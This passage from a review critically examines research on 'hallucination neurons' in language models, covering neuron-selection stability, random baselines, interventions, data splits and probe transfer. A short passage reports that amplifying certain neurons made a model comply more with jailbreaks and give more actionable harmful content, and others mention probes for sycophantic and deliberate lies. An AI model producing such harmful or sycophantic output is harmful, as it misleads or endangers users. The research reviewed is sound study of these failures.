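The bootstrap result of 0.47 is therefore strong evidence that at least some of the selected neurons have a real relation to the label. Vaddi and Vaddi's result is harder to interpret because they do not say what the seed changes when they describe the test. If it changes which examples the probe trains on, their conclusion is reasonable. If it changes only the order in which the software updates the weights, the agreement is not evidence that the signal is real. The disagreement would then be more worrying than in the bootstrap test, because about a third of each list would have changed even though the data stayed the same.

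Neither version of the test supports unique localisation, but a value of 0.47 does not show that the neurons have substitutes. Near-copies could be replacing each other, or neurons with weak but separate relations to the label could be moving on and off the list because they are close to the cut-off. The lists could also differ mainly in length. If all the neurons on a list of five also appear on a list of ten, the Jaccard similarity is 0.5.

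The limit of 0.7 is also stricter for short lists. If two lists of four neurons share three, their similarity is 0.6, so a pair passes only if all four neurons match. Two lists of 100 pass if they share at least 83. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are rough guidelines. The test would be better if it counted two neurons as a match when they correlate very strongly, since this would separate swaps between near-copies from real changes in the information the probe uses.

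Chen and colleagues studied fabricated references using an elastic net, 20 resamples and permuted labels. This procedure is better than a single L1 fit for finding neurons that relate reliably to the label. However, they do not report how often unselected neurons could replace the selected ones, so their final lists are evidence that the selected neurons predict the label consistently, but not that the signal is found only in those neurons.

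### Different neurons, similar predictions

Cavus and colleagues also compared the lists for different question sets. In Gemma 3 4B, the TriviaQA and BioASQ lists shared four neurons (a Jaccard similarity of 0.29), the TriviaQA and NQ-Open lists shared one, and the BioASQ and NQ-Open lists shared none. The TriviaQA list for Gemma shared three neurons with the BioASQ list for MedGemma. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 was in both the four-neuron and three-neuron overlaps, which makes it the researchers' best candidate for a neuron with a more general role.

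They calculated that an overlap of four neurons would have a probability of about 2 in 10¹⁷ if both lists were random draws from the whole model. This rules out coincidence, but the overlap could still have an uninteresting explanation. For example, an L1 probe favours neurons whose scores vary a lot, and the same neurons could vary a lot in both datasets. Comparing the lists with lists selected for an unrelated property of the same questions would better indicate how much overlap to expect.

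The overlap of 0.29 may also understate how far the two datasets involve the same neurons. Repeated selections on TriviaQA alone have a similarity of only 0.47, so the lists from the two datasets would not match perfectly even if hallucination involved the same neurons in both. The change of dataset therefore accounts for only part of the mismatch.

The transfer results are the study's most direct evidence of substitutes. The table gives the AUROC of a probe trained on the questions in the row and tested on those in the column. The number in brackets is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on correct answers and the accuracy on hallucinated ones, so 0.5 is chance.

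| Trained on | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 (0.712) | 0.868 (0.781) | 0.721 (0.653) |
| BioASQ | 0.626 (0.502) | 0.969 (0.913) | 0.646 (0.500) |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 (0.622) | 0.809 (0.540) | 0.702 (0.676) |

The NQ-Open probe reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ questions, although its list had no neurons in common with the BioASQ list. Two separate sets of neurons can therefore both predict hallucination on the same questions. The BioASQ probe scored higher, at 0.969, but the NQ-Open probe was not trained on any BioASQ labels.

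The TriviaQA probe scored slightly higher on NQ-Open than the probe trained on it (0.721 against 0.702), probably because the NQ-Open examples are hard to learn from. In another run, the NQ-Open probe scored only 0.628 on NQ-Open, so differences of a few hundredths between these probes mean little.

The BioASQ probe did best on its own questions and worst on the other two sets, where its balanced accuracy was at chance. This suggests that it put nearly all the answers in those sets into one class. It may have learned something specific to BioASQ, such as which types of biomedical question the model usually gets wrong. If so, its high AUROC and relatively stable list (similarity 0.69) would be evidence of a stable marker for the type of question rather than for hallucination.

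### How many random neurons do as well?

If hundreds of neurons carry related information, a large enough random set should contain plenty of it. Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) tested this in *NeuroActiSep*, using three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They measured each neuron's activation minus its gate input at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. To score a neuron, they took the difference in this value's average between questions the model then answered truthfully and questions on which it hallucinated, and multiplied it by the length of the neuron's column in the down-projection.

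They first used factual prompts from CounterFact to select as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, which is several thousand. The table gives the AUROC of linear probes on held-out CounterFact prompts. All the neuron sets in a column are the same size.

| Neurons in the probe | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random, average of 50 draws | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
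| Low scores but high variance | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Lowest scores | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

In all three models, random neurons predicted slightly better than the highest-scoring ones, probably because scoring neurons one at a time tends to select neurons that repeat the same information, whereas a random set is more varied. Thousands of low-scoring neurons together predicted little better than chance, so not all neurons carry the information. A random set probably does well because it includes enough of the neurons that do.

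Derogar Odolou and colleagues then tried much smaller sets of neurons on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions. They kept the neurons they had selected on CounterFact and retrained only the probe. For each size from 4 to 256 neurons, they drew 250 random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer as the selected set. Most of their high-scoring neurons were in the upper half of the model, so without this matching, the selected neurons could do better simply because later layers contain more information about the answer.

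On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the average random set at every size and in every model, and their advantage was largest in the smallest sets. A linear probe on 16 selected neurons did better than a probe on the whole residual stream after the last layer. On TruthfulQA, the selected neurons beat the random average up to 64 neurons in Mistral and up to 128 in Llama, but at no size in Qwen.

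The comparison uses the average of the 250 random sets, so it doesn't show how many of them matched the selected neurons. That number would be more informative for a claim that the neurons are unique. If none did as well, a random set would have less than about a 1% chance of matching the selected neurons. If 40 did, there would be many equally good sets, even if the average random set was much worse.

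The layers containing the neurons differ considerably between studies. According to *Current results*, the detailed results page for Nguyen's replication, 18 of the 38 hallucination neurons are in layers 0 to 10 of Gemma's 34. Derogar Odolou and colleagues worked with other models, but their score could also explain part of the contrast. It favours later layers because, unlike CETT, it does not divide by the length of the layer's output.

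*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared selected and random neurons within a single layer, using three medical language models and Llama 3.1 8B, with about 21,000 medical questions per model from four datasets. Selected neurons did better than random ones only in sets of fewer than about 50, and the two performed about equally in sets of about 300. An L1-penalised probe kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons, or 15% to 27% of one layer, compared with less than 0.1% of the whole model in the original study. The penalty may have been weaker, and the regression can keep many more neurons with 21,000 examples than with 2,000.

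Vankadaru and colleagues conclude that the hallucination signal is distributed and redundant. But their main tests combined all four datasets, and hallucination rates differed greatly between them. Meditron, one of the medical models, hallucinated on 74% of the questions in MedQA-USMLE, a set of medical exam questions, but on only 5% of those in PubMedQA-artificial, an automatically generated set based on research abstracts. A probe could therefore score well by detecting which dataset a question came from.

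We can use the published counts to calculate how well such a probe would do. The table compares the AUROC of the researchers' best probe and of 500 random neurons with that of a detector that ranks questions only by the hallucination rate of the dataset they come from. The last column gives the AUROC of probes that the researchers trained and tested only on MedQA-USMLE, which supplied about half of the questions.

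| Model | Best probe | 500 random neurons | Dataset alone | MedQA-USMLE only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.72 | 0.661 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.77 | 0.582 |
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.76 | 0.586 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.67 | 0.785 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, knowing only which dataset a question came from works almost as well as the best probe, so the random neurons may mainly have identified the question's format, which very many neurons can do. The evidence for a distributed hallucination signal is better in Llama 3.1 8B, where the probe also does well within one dataset, but comparing selected and random neurons within each dataset would be more convincing.

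The same study found that the list of top neurons depends heavily on the measure of activity. It ranked neurons once by CETT and once by the output of the gate, before multiplication with the up-projection. The two lists of 50 shared one to four neurons, although probes using the two measures differed in AUROC by less than 0.01. The best 50 neurons at the last token of the prompt were also nearly all different from the best 50 at the first token of the answer. The overall pattern of activations across questions was still very similar (0.86 to 0.95 by centred kernel alignment, where 1 is identical). This pattern could also reflect the four datasets, so it is not clear evidence of a stable hallucination signal.

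These results are compatible with those of Gao and colleagues, who found that about 35 selected neurons in Gemma 3 4B predicted hallucination on TriviaQA 15 percentage points better than random ones. The later studies also found an advantage for selected neurons in sets of this size. A short list of selected neurons can predict hallucination very efficiently even if 300 random neurons contain much the same information.

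### Separating the ranking from the probe

When researchers test selected neurons with a probe, the result depends on both the probe and the neurons. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, separated these effects by testing each neuron ranking with more than one probe. They studied grammatical properties such as gender and tense in a multilingual version of BERT. Their "neurons" were the 768 coordinates of a layer's output rather than MLP neurons.

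The researchers ranked the neurons in three ways. A linear probe produced one ranking, and a Gaussian probe, which assumes that each neuron's values follow a bell curve, produced another. The third ranking used no probe and ordered the neurons by how much their average values differed between labels. For 156 combinations of language, property and layer, the researchers then gave both probes the highest-ranked neurons from each ranking, the lowest-ranked ones, and random ones.

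In slightly less than half of these cases, the highest-ranked neurons did better than random ones, and random ones did better than the lowest-ranked, as expected, whichever probe was used. In most of the others, one probe did better with random or even the lowest-ranked neurons than the other did with its own highest-ranked neurons. Someone who compared each method only with its own probe could therefore have mistaken the worst neurons for the best ones.

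Part of the Gaussian probe's advantage came from memorising which words had which label. With small sets of neurons, the linear probe did better using the Gaussian ranking than using its own, so a probe doesn't always produce the best ranking for itself.

The results of Derogar Odolou and colleagues show how much the choice of probe can matter. For Mistral on TriviaQA, a linear probe on their selected neurons had an AUROC of 0.802, while a small neural network on the same neurons reached 0.843. This improvement of 0.041 came entirely from changing the probe and is larger than any difference between high-scoring and random neurons in their tests with several thousand neurons.

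A ranking could also be good for prediction without finding the neurons the model uses. Antverg and Belinkov shifted the highest-ranked neurons towards their average values for another label and checked whether the model changed the grammatical form of a word but kept the word. The ranking by differences in average values was usually the most effective at this, although it was often the worst of the three for prediction. Shifting 50 neurons from this ranking made the model change the gender and keep the word in 37% of its predictions for Spanish. Setting the same neurons to zero never did this and caused errors in only 1% of predictions.

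### Random neurons in intervention tests

Cavus and colleagues tested whether the neurons they had selected affect the accuracy of the model's answers. They set the neurons' activations to zero or doubled them, and compared the results with an intervention on the same number of random neurons from the same layers. They used 500 questions per condition and five random seeds. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

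| Model and questions | Selected neurons at zero | No change | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 47.2 | 49.6 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 47.7 | 48.6 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

There is only weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the selected neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random neurons. On TriviaQA, zeroing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, but intervening on random neurons also lowered it by 1.4 points. On BioASQ, zeroing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while intervening on random neurons raised it by 1.8. The researchers report a single figure for random neurons in each row and don't indicate how much it varies between random sets.

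In their significance test, they compared the model's answers when the selected neurons were set to zero with its unmodified answers, and found a difference (p < 0.001 on TriviaQA and p = 0.026 on BioASQ). To support a claim about these particular neurons, they would need to compare the effect of zeroing them with the effect of zeroing many random sets.

Another problem is that accuracy fell in both models whether the neurons were set to zero or doubled. If the neurons promoted hallucination, setting them to zero should make the answers more accurate, and only doubling them should make the answers less accurate. The result looks more like general disruption than control over hallucination. Accuracy may also have fallen both ways because Cavus and colleagues kept neurons with negative weights, which are more active when the answer is correct, so the effects of the two kinds of neuron partly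 cancelled out.

Nguyen's results are better evidence of a specific effect, though on a different behaviour. Amplifying the 38 neurons made Gemma 3 4B more likely to follow false information in its prompt, by 6.3 percentage points on the FaithEval test. Amplifying random neurons had no such effect. Gao and colleagues did not describe this control for their own compliance tests. However, the intervention changed the outcome on only 14% of the questions.

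Nguyen also found two measurement errors that had distorted the results. At high amplification, the model started writing out the text of its chosen answer rather than the letter. The scoring program looked for a letter, so it counted these responses as non-compliant, and the model seemed to resist false information again. When Nguyen matched the text instead, compliance continued to rise.

The second error affected the test with jailbreaks. When Nguyen cut responses off after 256 tokens, amplification seemed to raise the share of harmful responses by 6.2 percentage points. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, the increase was 3.0 points and no longer statistically significant. The unmodified model often began with a long disclaimer, so the shorter limit cut off the response before the harmful part. Amplification shortened the disclaimers, so more of the harmful content appeared within the limit.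 It also made that content worse, raising the share of highly actionable responses from 3.8% to 14.0%.

Vankadaru and colleagues tried to correct medical answers by intervening on selected neurons, and found no reliable advantage over random ones. The interventions changed the model's output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. None of their 16 combinations of model and dataset gave a significant result after correction for multiple tests. Some combinations had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers in the test set, so those tests could easily have missed a small effect. The researchers also intervened on only one layer at a time.

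In the citation study, Chen and colleagues zeroed the neurons selected for each part of a reference. Accuracy rose from 76.3% to 82.8% for titles and from 17.5% to 23.7% for authors, but it hardly changed for document identifiers and fell for years and venues. Each condition had only about 100 references, so a difference of six points could easily be due to chance. Accuracy was higher after zeroing the selected neurons than after zeroing random ones on four of the five parts (p = 0.062), but mainly because zeroing random neurons lowered accuracy so much. Title accuracy fell to 59.9%, a surprisingly large drop for at most a few hundred neurons out of 1.77 million.

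Amplification had a clearer effect. When Chen and colleagues multiplied the activations of the title neurons by four, title accuracy fell to 4.7%. Amplifying the neurons for each of the other four parts also lowered accuracy on that part. However, they ran the random control only with neurons set to zero, so amplifying a similar number of other neurons might do as much harm.

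## Changing the data: splits by question, entity, template and domain

If held-out examples share questions, names or wording with the training examples, a probe can score well by recognising those instead of detecting false answers. A good score then doesn't show that the probe works on new data.

### What each split removes

Suppose researchers ask a model 200 questions, sample ten responses to each, and put a random 80% of the responses in the training set. If they keep only questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, all ten responses to a question have the same label. For each test response, the chance that none of the other nine responses to the same question is in the training set is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. A probe that reads hundreds of thousands of neurons could easily learn to tell the questions apart and return each one's label. To prevent this,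 researchers hold out whole questions.

The two sides of a split can still share entities or wording. A model that has learned nothing about an obscure footballer will get most questions about him wrong, and a probe can learn to recognise his name. A split by entity puts all questions about the same person or thing on one side. A split by template does the same for questions with the same wording, such as "Where was X born?".

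| Held out | What a probe can no longer use | What it may still use |
|---|---|---|
| Random responses | Accidents of a single response | Which question it is |
| Questions | The identity of the question | Which person or thing it is about |
| Entities or word types | Familiar names or words | How the question is worded |
| Templates | Familiar wording | The dataset's mix of topics, style and labelling |
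| Datasets | The habits of one dataset | The answer format |
| Tasks | The answer format and the meaning of an error | Only what the tasks have in common |

A split further down the table doesn't always meet the conditions of the splits above it. For example, holding out templates can leave the same people in both the training and test sets.

A neuron that detects a topic can pass several of these tests. Suppose half the questions in a dataset are about sport and half about chemistry, and the model answers 80% of the sport questions correctly but 20% of the chemistry questions. One neuron is active on every chemistry question and no sport questions. Chemistry accounts for 80% of the false answers and 20% of the correct ones, so the neuron predicts false answers with an AUROC of 0.80. The score is the same whether researchers split by response, question, entity or template, as long as both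 sides of the split contain both topics.

Within chemistry alone, the neuron's AUROC is 0.5 because its value never changes. In a second dataset, the two percentages are swapped, so the model knows chemistry well and sport badly, and the AUROC is 0.20. The neuron detects chemistry in both datasets, although the change in AUROC might make its role look reversed.

The hallucination probe of Gao and colleagues passed a split by dataset in nearly every case. All the datasets consisted of open-ended questions, so the split did not test the probe on a different task.

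### Control tasks and memorised words

In part-of-speech tagging, the same word usually has the same tag, so a probe can do well by recognising words and recalling their tags. To check for this, Durrani and colleagues gave each distinct word a random tag, the same one everywhere it occurred. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) had introduced this test, called a control task, and applied it to ELMo. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

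| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network was 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points more accurate on the random ones. Its accuracy on the real tags is therefore poor evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, though this doesn't prove that the network memorised those tags.

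Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may have done better on the first layer only because words are easier to identify there. Something similar could affect the hallucination neurons, since many of those Nguyen selected are in early layers.

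A control task only works if the random labels belong to something that appears in both training and test data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says more loosely that a control task "assigns random labels to inputs". If every occurrence of a word had its own random label, no probe could beat chance on held-out text, however much it memorised. Shuffling labels across individual occurrences tests whether a search finds chance correlations. A control task instead tests whether a probe can use repeated items. For hallucination, researchers could give each entity a random label and test whether a probe predicts that label on new questions about the same entity.

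The best possible score on the control task depends on how many test words also occur in training. If none do, memorisation cannot help. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how language models count the letters in a word, used a split with no shared words instead of a control task. With enough data, this is usually the cleaner solution because it prevents memorisation instead of estimating it.

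*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that choosing probes by selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, and argues for using the most accurate probe even when its selectivity is low. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that selectivity ranked the paper's own method last, although its other tests favoured that method. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random tags comes only from the probe. The comparison of ELMo's layers supports this objection, because the same kind of probe learned the random tags more easily from one layer than from the other.

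### One neuron with several apparent meanings

Researchers often interpret a neuron by looking at the texts on which it is most active. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how much the interpretation depends on the choice of texts. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 was most active on those about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, it was most active on sentences that described historical events and began with a date. In novels, it was most active on sentences about characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

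The "neurons" here are the 768 coordinates of the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a whole sentence, not MLP neurons. For 25 of them, each in one dataset, the researchers examined the ten sentences that activated the neuron most. They did the same for random directions, and also examined sets of sentences chosen at random. Two annotators both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, 82% of the random directions and 14% of the random sets. Across the four datasets, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

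Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the ten sentences furthest in any direction are likely to have something in common. The four datasets also occupy different regions of the space, and a linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. As a result, the same direction leads to different sentences in each dataset. A clear pattern in one dataset is therefore weak evidence of what a neuron represents.

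A neuron can still have a stable meaning when its ten most activating sentences show different patterns in different datasets, because those sentences are a tiny and unusual part of the data. The researchers also divided all the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the frequency of each of 915 words rose or fell steadily from one group to the next. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs in a single dataset, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs. In more than three quarters of those, the frequency changed in the same direction in every dataset, whereas independent directions would agree in one case in eight. So some relations between neurons and words are stable across datasets, even where the most activating sentences differ.

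Later researchers have tried to avoid the illusion by mixing their texts. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that predict a particular next token and, for each neuron, used prompts from at least two parts of a varied text collection.

### Hallucination neurons in six domains

Vaddi and Vaddi tested hallucination probes across domains, using five models with three to eight billion parameters. They used six datasets: TriviaQA for general knowledge, CaseHOLD for law, FinancialPhraseBank for the tone of financial news, ARC-Challenge for school science, ETHICS for moral judgement, and Devign for security flaws in code. For each model and dataset, they asked 1,000 questions, recorded the neurons' scores, and trained an L1-penalised probe to predict whether the answer was wrong. They tested every probe on all six datasets.

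The table gives the AUROC averaged over the five models. Each row is a training set, with its answer format in brackets.

| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (free text) | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal (five options) | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial (three classes) | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
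| Science (four options) | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral (two classes) | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code (two classes) | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

The average was 0.783 within a domain (95% confidence interval 0.742 to 0.821) and 0.563 across domains (0.545 to 0.581). Vaddi and Vaddi shuffled the domain labels 10,000 times and found that a gap this large (0.220) would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.001). The gap appeared in every model, ranging from 0.160 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.294 in Phi-3.5-mini, with no clear relation to model size. This is strong evidence that these probes mostly fail to transfer between these datasets.

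Single results are much less reliable than the averages, because the test sets had only 26 to 264 examples. In Llama 3.1 8B, the general-knowledge probe scored 0.876 on moral questions and the probe trained on moral questions scored 0.805, but that test had only 26 examples. The paper also gives a second set of within-domain estimates, with confidence intervals. In 6 of 30 cases, the first estimate falls outside the interval around the second. For example, the two estimates for Llama on financial text are 0.890 and 0.662. The second set averages 0.793, so the discrepancies hardly affect the overall result.

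The significance tests for single probes are also weaker than they look. Vaddi and Vaddi retrained each probe on only 20 shuffled sets of labels, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.0476. They report that 57 of 60 probes (30 for direct answers and 30 for step-by-step reasoning) remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. But 57 probes could pass that correction only if their p-values were 0.0475 or less, so strictly none of them passes. The confidence intervals are better evidence that most of the probes work within their own domain.

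The paper's neuron count for Llama 3.1 8B is twice what its stated dimensions give. This is probably a slip, because the count for Qwen2.5-3B is not doubled.

### Different neurons or different tasks?

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that each domain has its own population of hallucination neurons. Their argument relies especially on probes that scored below chance in another domain, which happened in 42 of the 150 cross-domain tests. In Nemotron-Mini-4B, the probe trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, and in Phi-3.5-mini, the legal probe scored 0.256. Both test sets were large enough that these scores are unlikely to be luck. Vaddi and Vaddi interpret such results as active interference, in which neurons that predict errors in one domain predict correct answers in another.

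But these results are evidence against separate populations of neurons. Reversing the sign of the Nemotron probe's output would raise its AUROC on moral errors from 0.210 to 0.790, so the neurons selected for code predict moral errors much better than they predict errors on code, where the AUROC was 0.563. The same neurons carry information in both domains, but their relation to the error label is reversed.

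The reversal could arise because the datasets differ in how often "yes" is the right answer. Suppose "yes" is right for 80% of the questions in one task, and the model answers "yes" or "no" at random. Then 80% of its false answers are "no", compared with 20% of its correct ones, so a neuron that is active whenever the model answers "no" predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.80. In another task, where "no" is right 80% of the time, the same neuron has an AUROC of 0.20. The neuron doesn't detect anything like uncertainty or invention in either task. Vaddi and Vaddi do not report how often each answer was right or how often the models were wrong, so we cannot tell how much of the reversal this explains.

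The datasets also differ in what counts as an error. A wrong answer in TriviaQA is usually a false statement of fact. In FinancialPhraseBank it is a disagreement with the annotators about the tone of a sentence, and in Devign it is a wrong judgement about whether code is vulnerable. There is little reason to expect a neuron that detects invented facts to detect these other errors.

Answer format could also explain the best transfer results. The legal and science probes worked fairly well on each other's questions, with average scores of 0.698 and 0.722, and reached 0.873 and 0.845 in Mistral 7B. Law and science are the only two multiple-choice datasets, though Vaddi and Vaddi suggest the probes transfer because both subjects involve similar logical reasoning. In Mistral, the same legal probe scored 0.351 on general knowledge and 0.374 on moral questions, which could happen if it had learned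 something about how the model chooses between listed options. The moral and code datasets also share a format and show almost no transfer, but the code probes barely work even on code, so there is little to transfer.

The form of the response also affected the selection. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning on the same general-knowledge questions, the number of neurons selected fell from 131 to 55 in Nemotron and rose from 71 to 171 in Phi-3.5-mini.

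Vaddi and Vaddi warn that suppressing neurons from the wrong domain might increase hallucination. Their own intervention does not support this. Setting the selected neurons to zero in three models changed the error rate by 0.19 percentage points within a domain and 0.01 points across domains, and neither scaling the neurons down nor amplifying them had a significant effect. The warning relies on the below-chance AUROCs, which measure only how well the neurons predict hallucination.

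Hallucination may still involve different neurons in different domains. Testing this would require domains with the same answer format, the same labelling rule and a similar balance of answers. Cavus and colleagues came closer to these conditions with TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, which all contain open-ended questions, and they labelled all the answers by the same rule. All six transfers between these datasets beat chance. The two studies are compatible, because a sparse probe can carry over from trivia to biomedical questions and still fail when the task changes to classifying news or code. Vaddi and Vaddi had only one open-ended dataset, so they could not test the kind of transfer that worked for Cavus and colleagues.

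### Would a dense probe fall as far?

Even when the domains match perfectly, researchers need to train a dense probe, which reads all the neurons, on the same data to tell whether sparsity caused a failure to transfer. If the sparse probe falls from 0.78 to 0.56 and the dense one from 0.85 to 0.60, reading all the neurons does little to improve transfer. If the dense probe falls only to 0.80, the sparse probe has left out neurons that carry a more general signal. Vaddi and Vaddi report no such comparison.

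Studies of dense probes on other data suggest that much of the fall is unrelated to sparsity. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes with an L2 penalty on the coordinates of a layer's output in Qwen2.5 7B and two other models, to predict whether a model's answers were correct. Probes trained on three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA) worked on each other's data. Probes for biology questions and for two sets of mathematical problems mostly did not transfer. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) likewise found that linear probes performed near chance outside their training data, even between similar question-answering tasks.

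Dense probes often do much better when the task stays the same. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) reports that a probe for unsupported statements lost little performance when moved between collections of news articles. In *Rift* (2026), a probe for deliberate lies trained on one subject (geography, science or history) had a perfect AUROC on the other two. *Rift* did not test a change of format. Together with the results of Azizian and colleagues, these findings suggest that changing the task hurts performance more than changing the subject, though biology seems to be an exception.

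A probe can transfer to another dataset without access to the activations of the model that produced the false answer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained dense probes on the activations of an "observer" model while it read text written by other models. The probes scored between 0.837 and 0.943 when transferred to HaluEval, another question-answering dataset. The observer did not write the text, so its activations can only reflect properties of what it read. Good transfer therefore does not prove that a probe has found the mechanism that causes hallucination.

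Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes on the same inputs, and these did as well as the dense probes on their own tasks. The sparse probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared more than 30% of their selected coordinates, whereas most other pairs shared less than 15%. The weights of the dense probes showed a similar pattern, with a cosine similarity (1 for parallel vectors, 0 for perpendicular ones) above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions but below 0.5 for most pairs. The researchers conclude that each task has its own direction for truth.

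Low overlap and low cosine similarity can exaggerate the difference between two probes, however. Suppose one probe reads only neuron 1, another reads only neuron 2, and the two neurons correlate at 0.97. The probes share no neurons and their weights have a cosine similarity of 0, but they make nearly the same predictions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used a measure that takes these correlations into account:

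aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

where a and b are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, 0.97 in the example. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

Ying and colleagues trained dense probes on Llama 3.3 70B. The probes transferred well among five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) but failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. In another dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers counted true statements as lies because they went against what the user expected. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of only about 0.28 on the ordinary datasets, most likely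 because it had partly learned to detect truth with the labels reversed. An AUROC well below chance can therefore come from a shared signal.

A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one. Ying and colleagues argue that some directions are common to all the domains, and that probes trained on one domain failed to find them. This is a good reason not to treat poor transfer between pairs of domains as proof of separate mechanisms. But a probe trained on everything could also succeed by adding together a separate cue for each domain. Azizian and colleagues found that training one probe on all their tasks worked about as well as adding up the weights of separately trained probes. They also ran a stricter test, training on several tasks and holding out another completely, and performance fell substantially on every held-out task.

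### Concepts correlated on purpose

None of these splits helps if two properties occur together in both the training and test data. Suppose a neuron tracks positive sentiment perfectly, and sentiment has a correlation of 0.9 with scientific subject matter in the training data, so the neuron's correlation with scientific subject matter is also 0.9. If the neuron that actually tracks scientific subject matter is noisy, with a correlation of 0.85, a probe with an L1 penalty selects the sentiment neuron first. The sentiment neuron is useless for detecting science on data where the two properties are unrelated.

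Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, created such correlations to see when interpretability methods fail. They used grammar rules to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). The researchers then repeated some training sentences so that two properties, such as positive sentiment and the science domain, were correlated by a chosen amount. They studied the models Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B.

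Linear probes identified the concepts equally well at every correlation up to 0.5, then got worse. Up to a correlation of 0.9, they still did better than the sparse autoencoders, which learn their units without labels. Moderate correlations in the training data may therefore do little harm, at least to a linear probe trained on many simple sentences. Hallucination studies have far fewer examples, and the properties that correlate with the label are unknown.

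Most of the autoencoders' units responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many units. Mueller and colleagues counted the units per concept with k-sparse probes, whose performance generally stopped improving at about ten units. That is still very sparse, but it would be wrong to claim that a single unit represents each concept.

The researchers then raised the activation of the unit most correlated with each concept and measured the effect on all the concepts. Their selectivity score, which is unrelated to the one for control tasks, is the effect on the intended concept divided by the sum of the effects on the others. Average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.84. A score of 0.25 means the unintended effects added up to four times the intended one. Changing two units together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interactions between units do not explain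 the unintended effects. A unit can therefore respond to one concept in data that contain several, and still change the others when researchers steer with it.

### Which split each claim needs

The right split depends on how far researchers want a claim to reach.

| Claim about a short list of neurons | Test it needs |
|---|---|
| It predicts false answers to new questions of the same kind | Hold out whole questions, and score each topic separately |
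| It works for unfamiliar people, things or words | Hold out entities or word types |
| It detects false answers rather than their wording | Hold out templates, and include true and false answers for each one |
| It is a general warning signal for hallucination | Train on several tasks and hold out another |
| Each domain has its own hallucination neurons | Use the same answer format and labelling in every domain, and compare the differences with those between repeated selections in one domain |
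| A short list generalises worse than the whole network | Train a sparse and a dense probe on the same splits |

The strictest split isn't always the most useful. Someone who wants to catch false answers from a trivia chatbot needs neurons that work on new questions, people and wording, but those neurons don't need to predict errors about security flaws in code.

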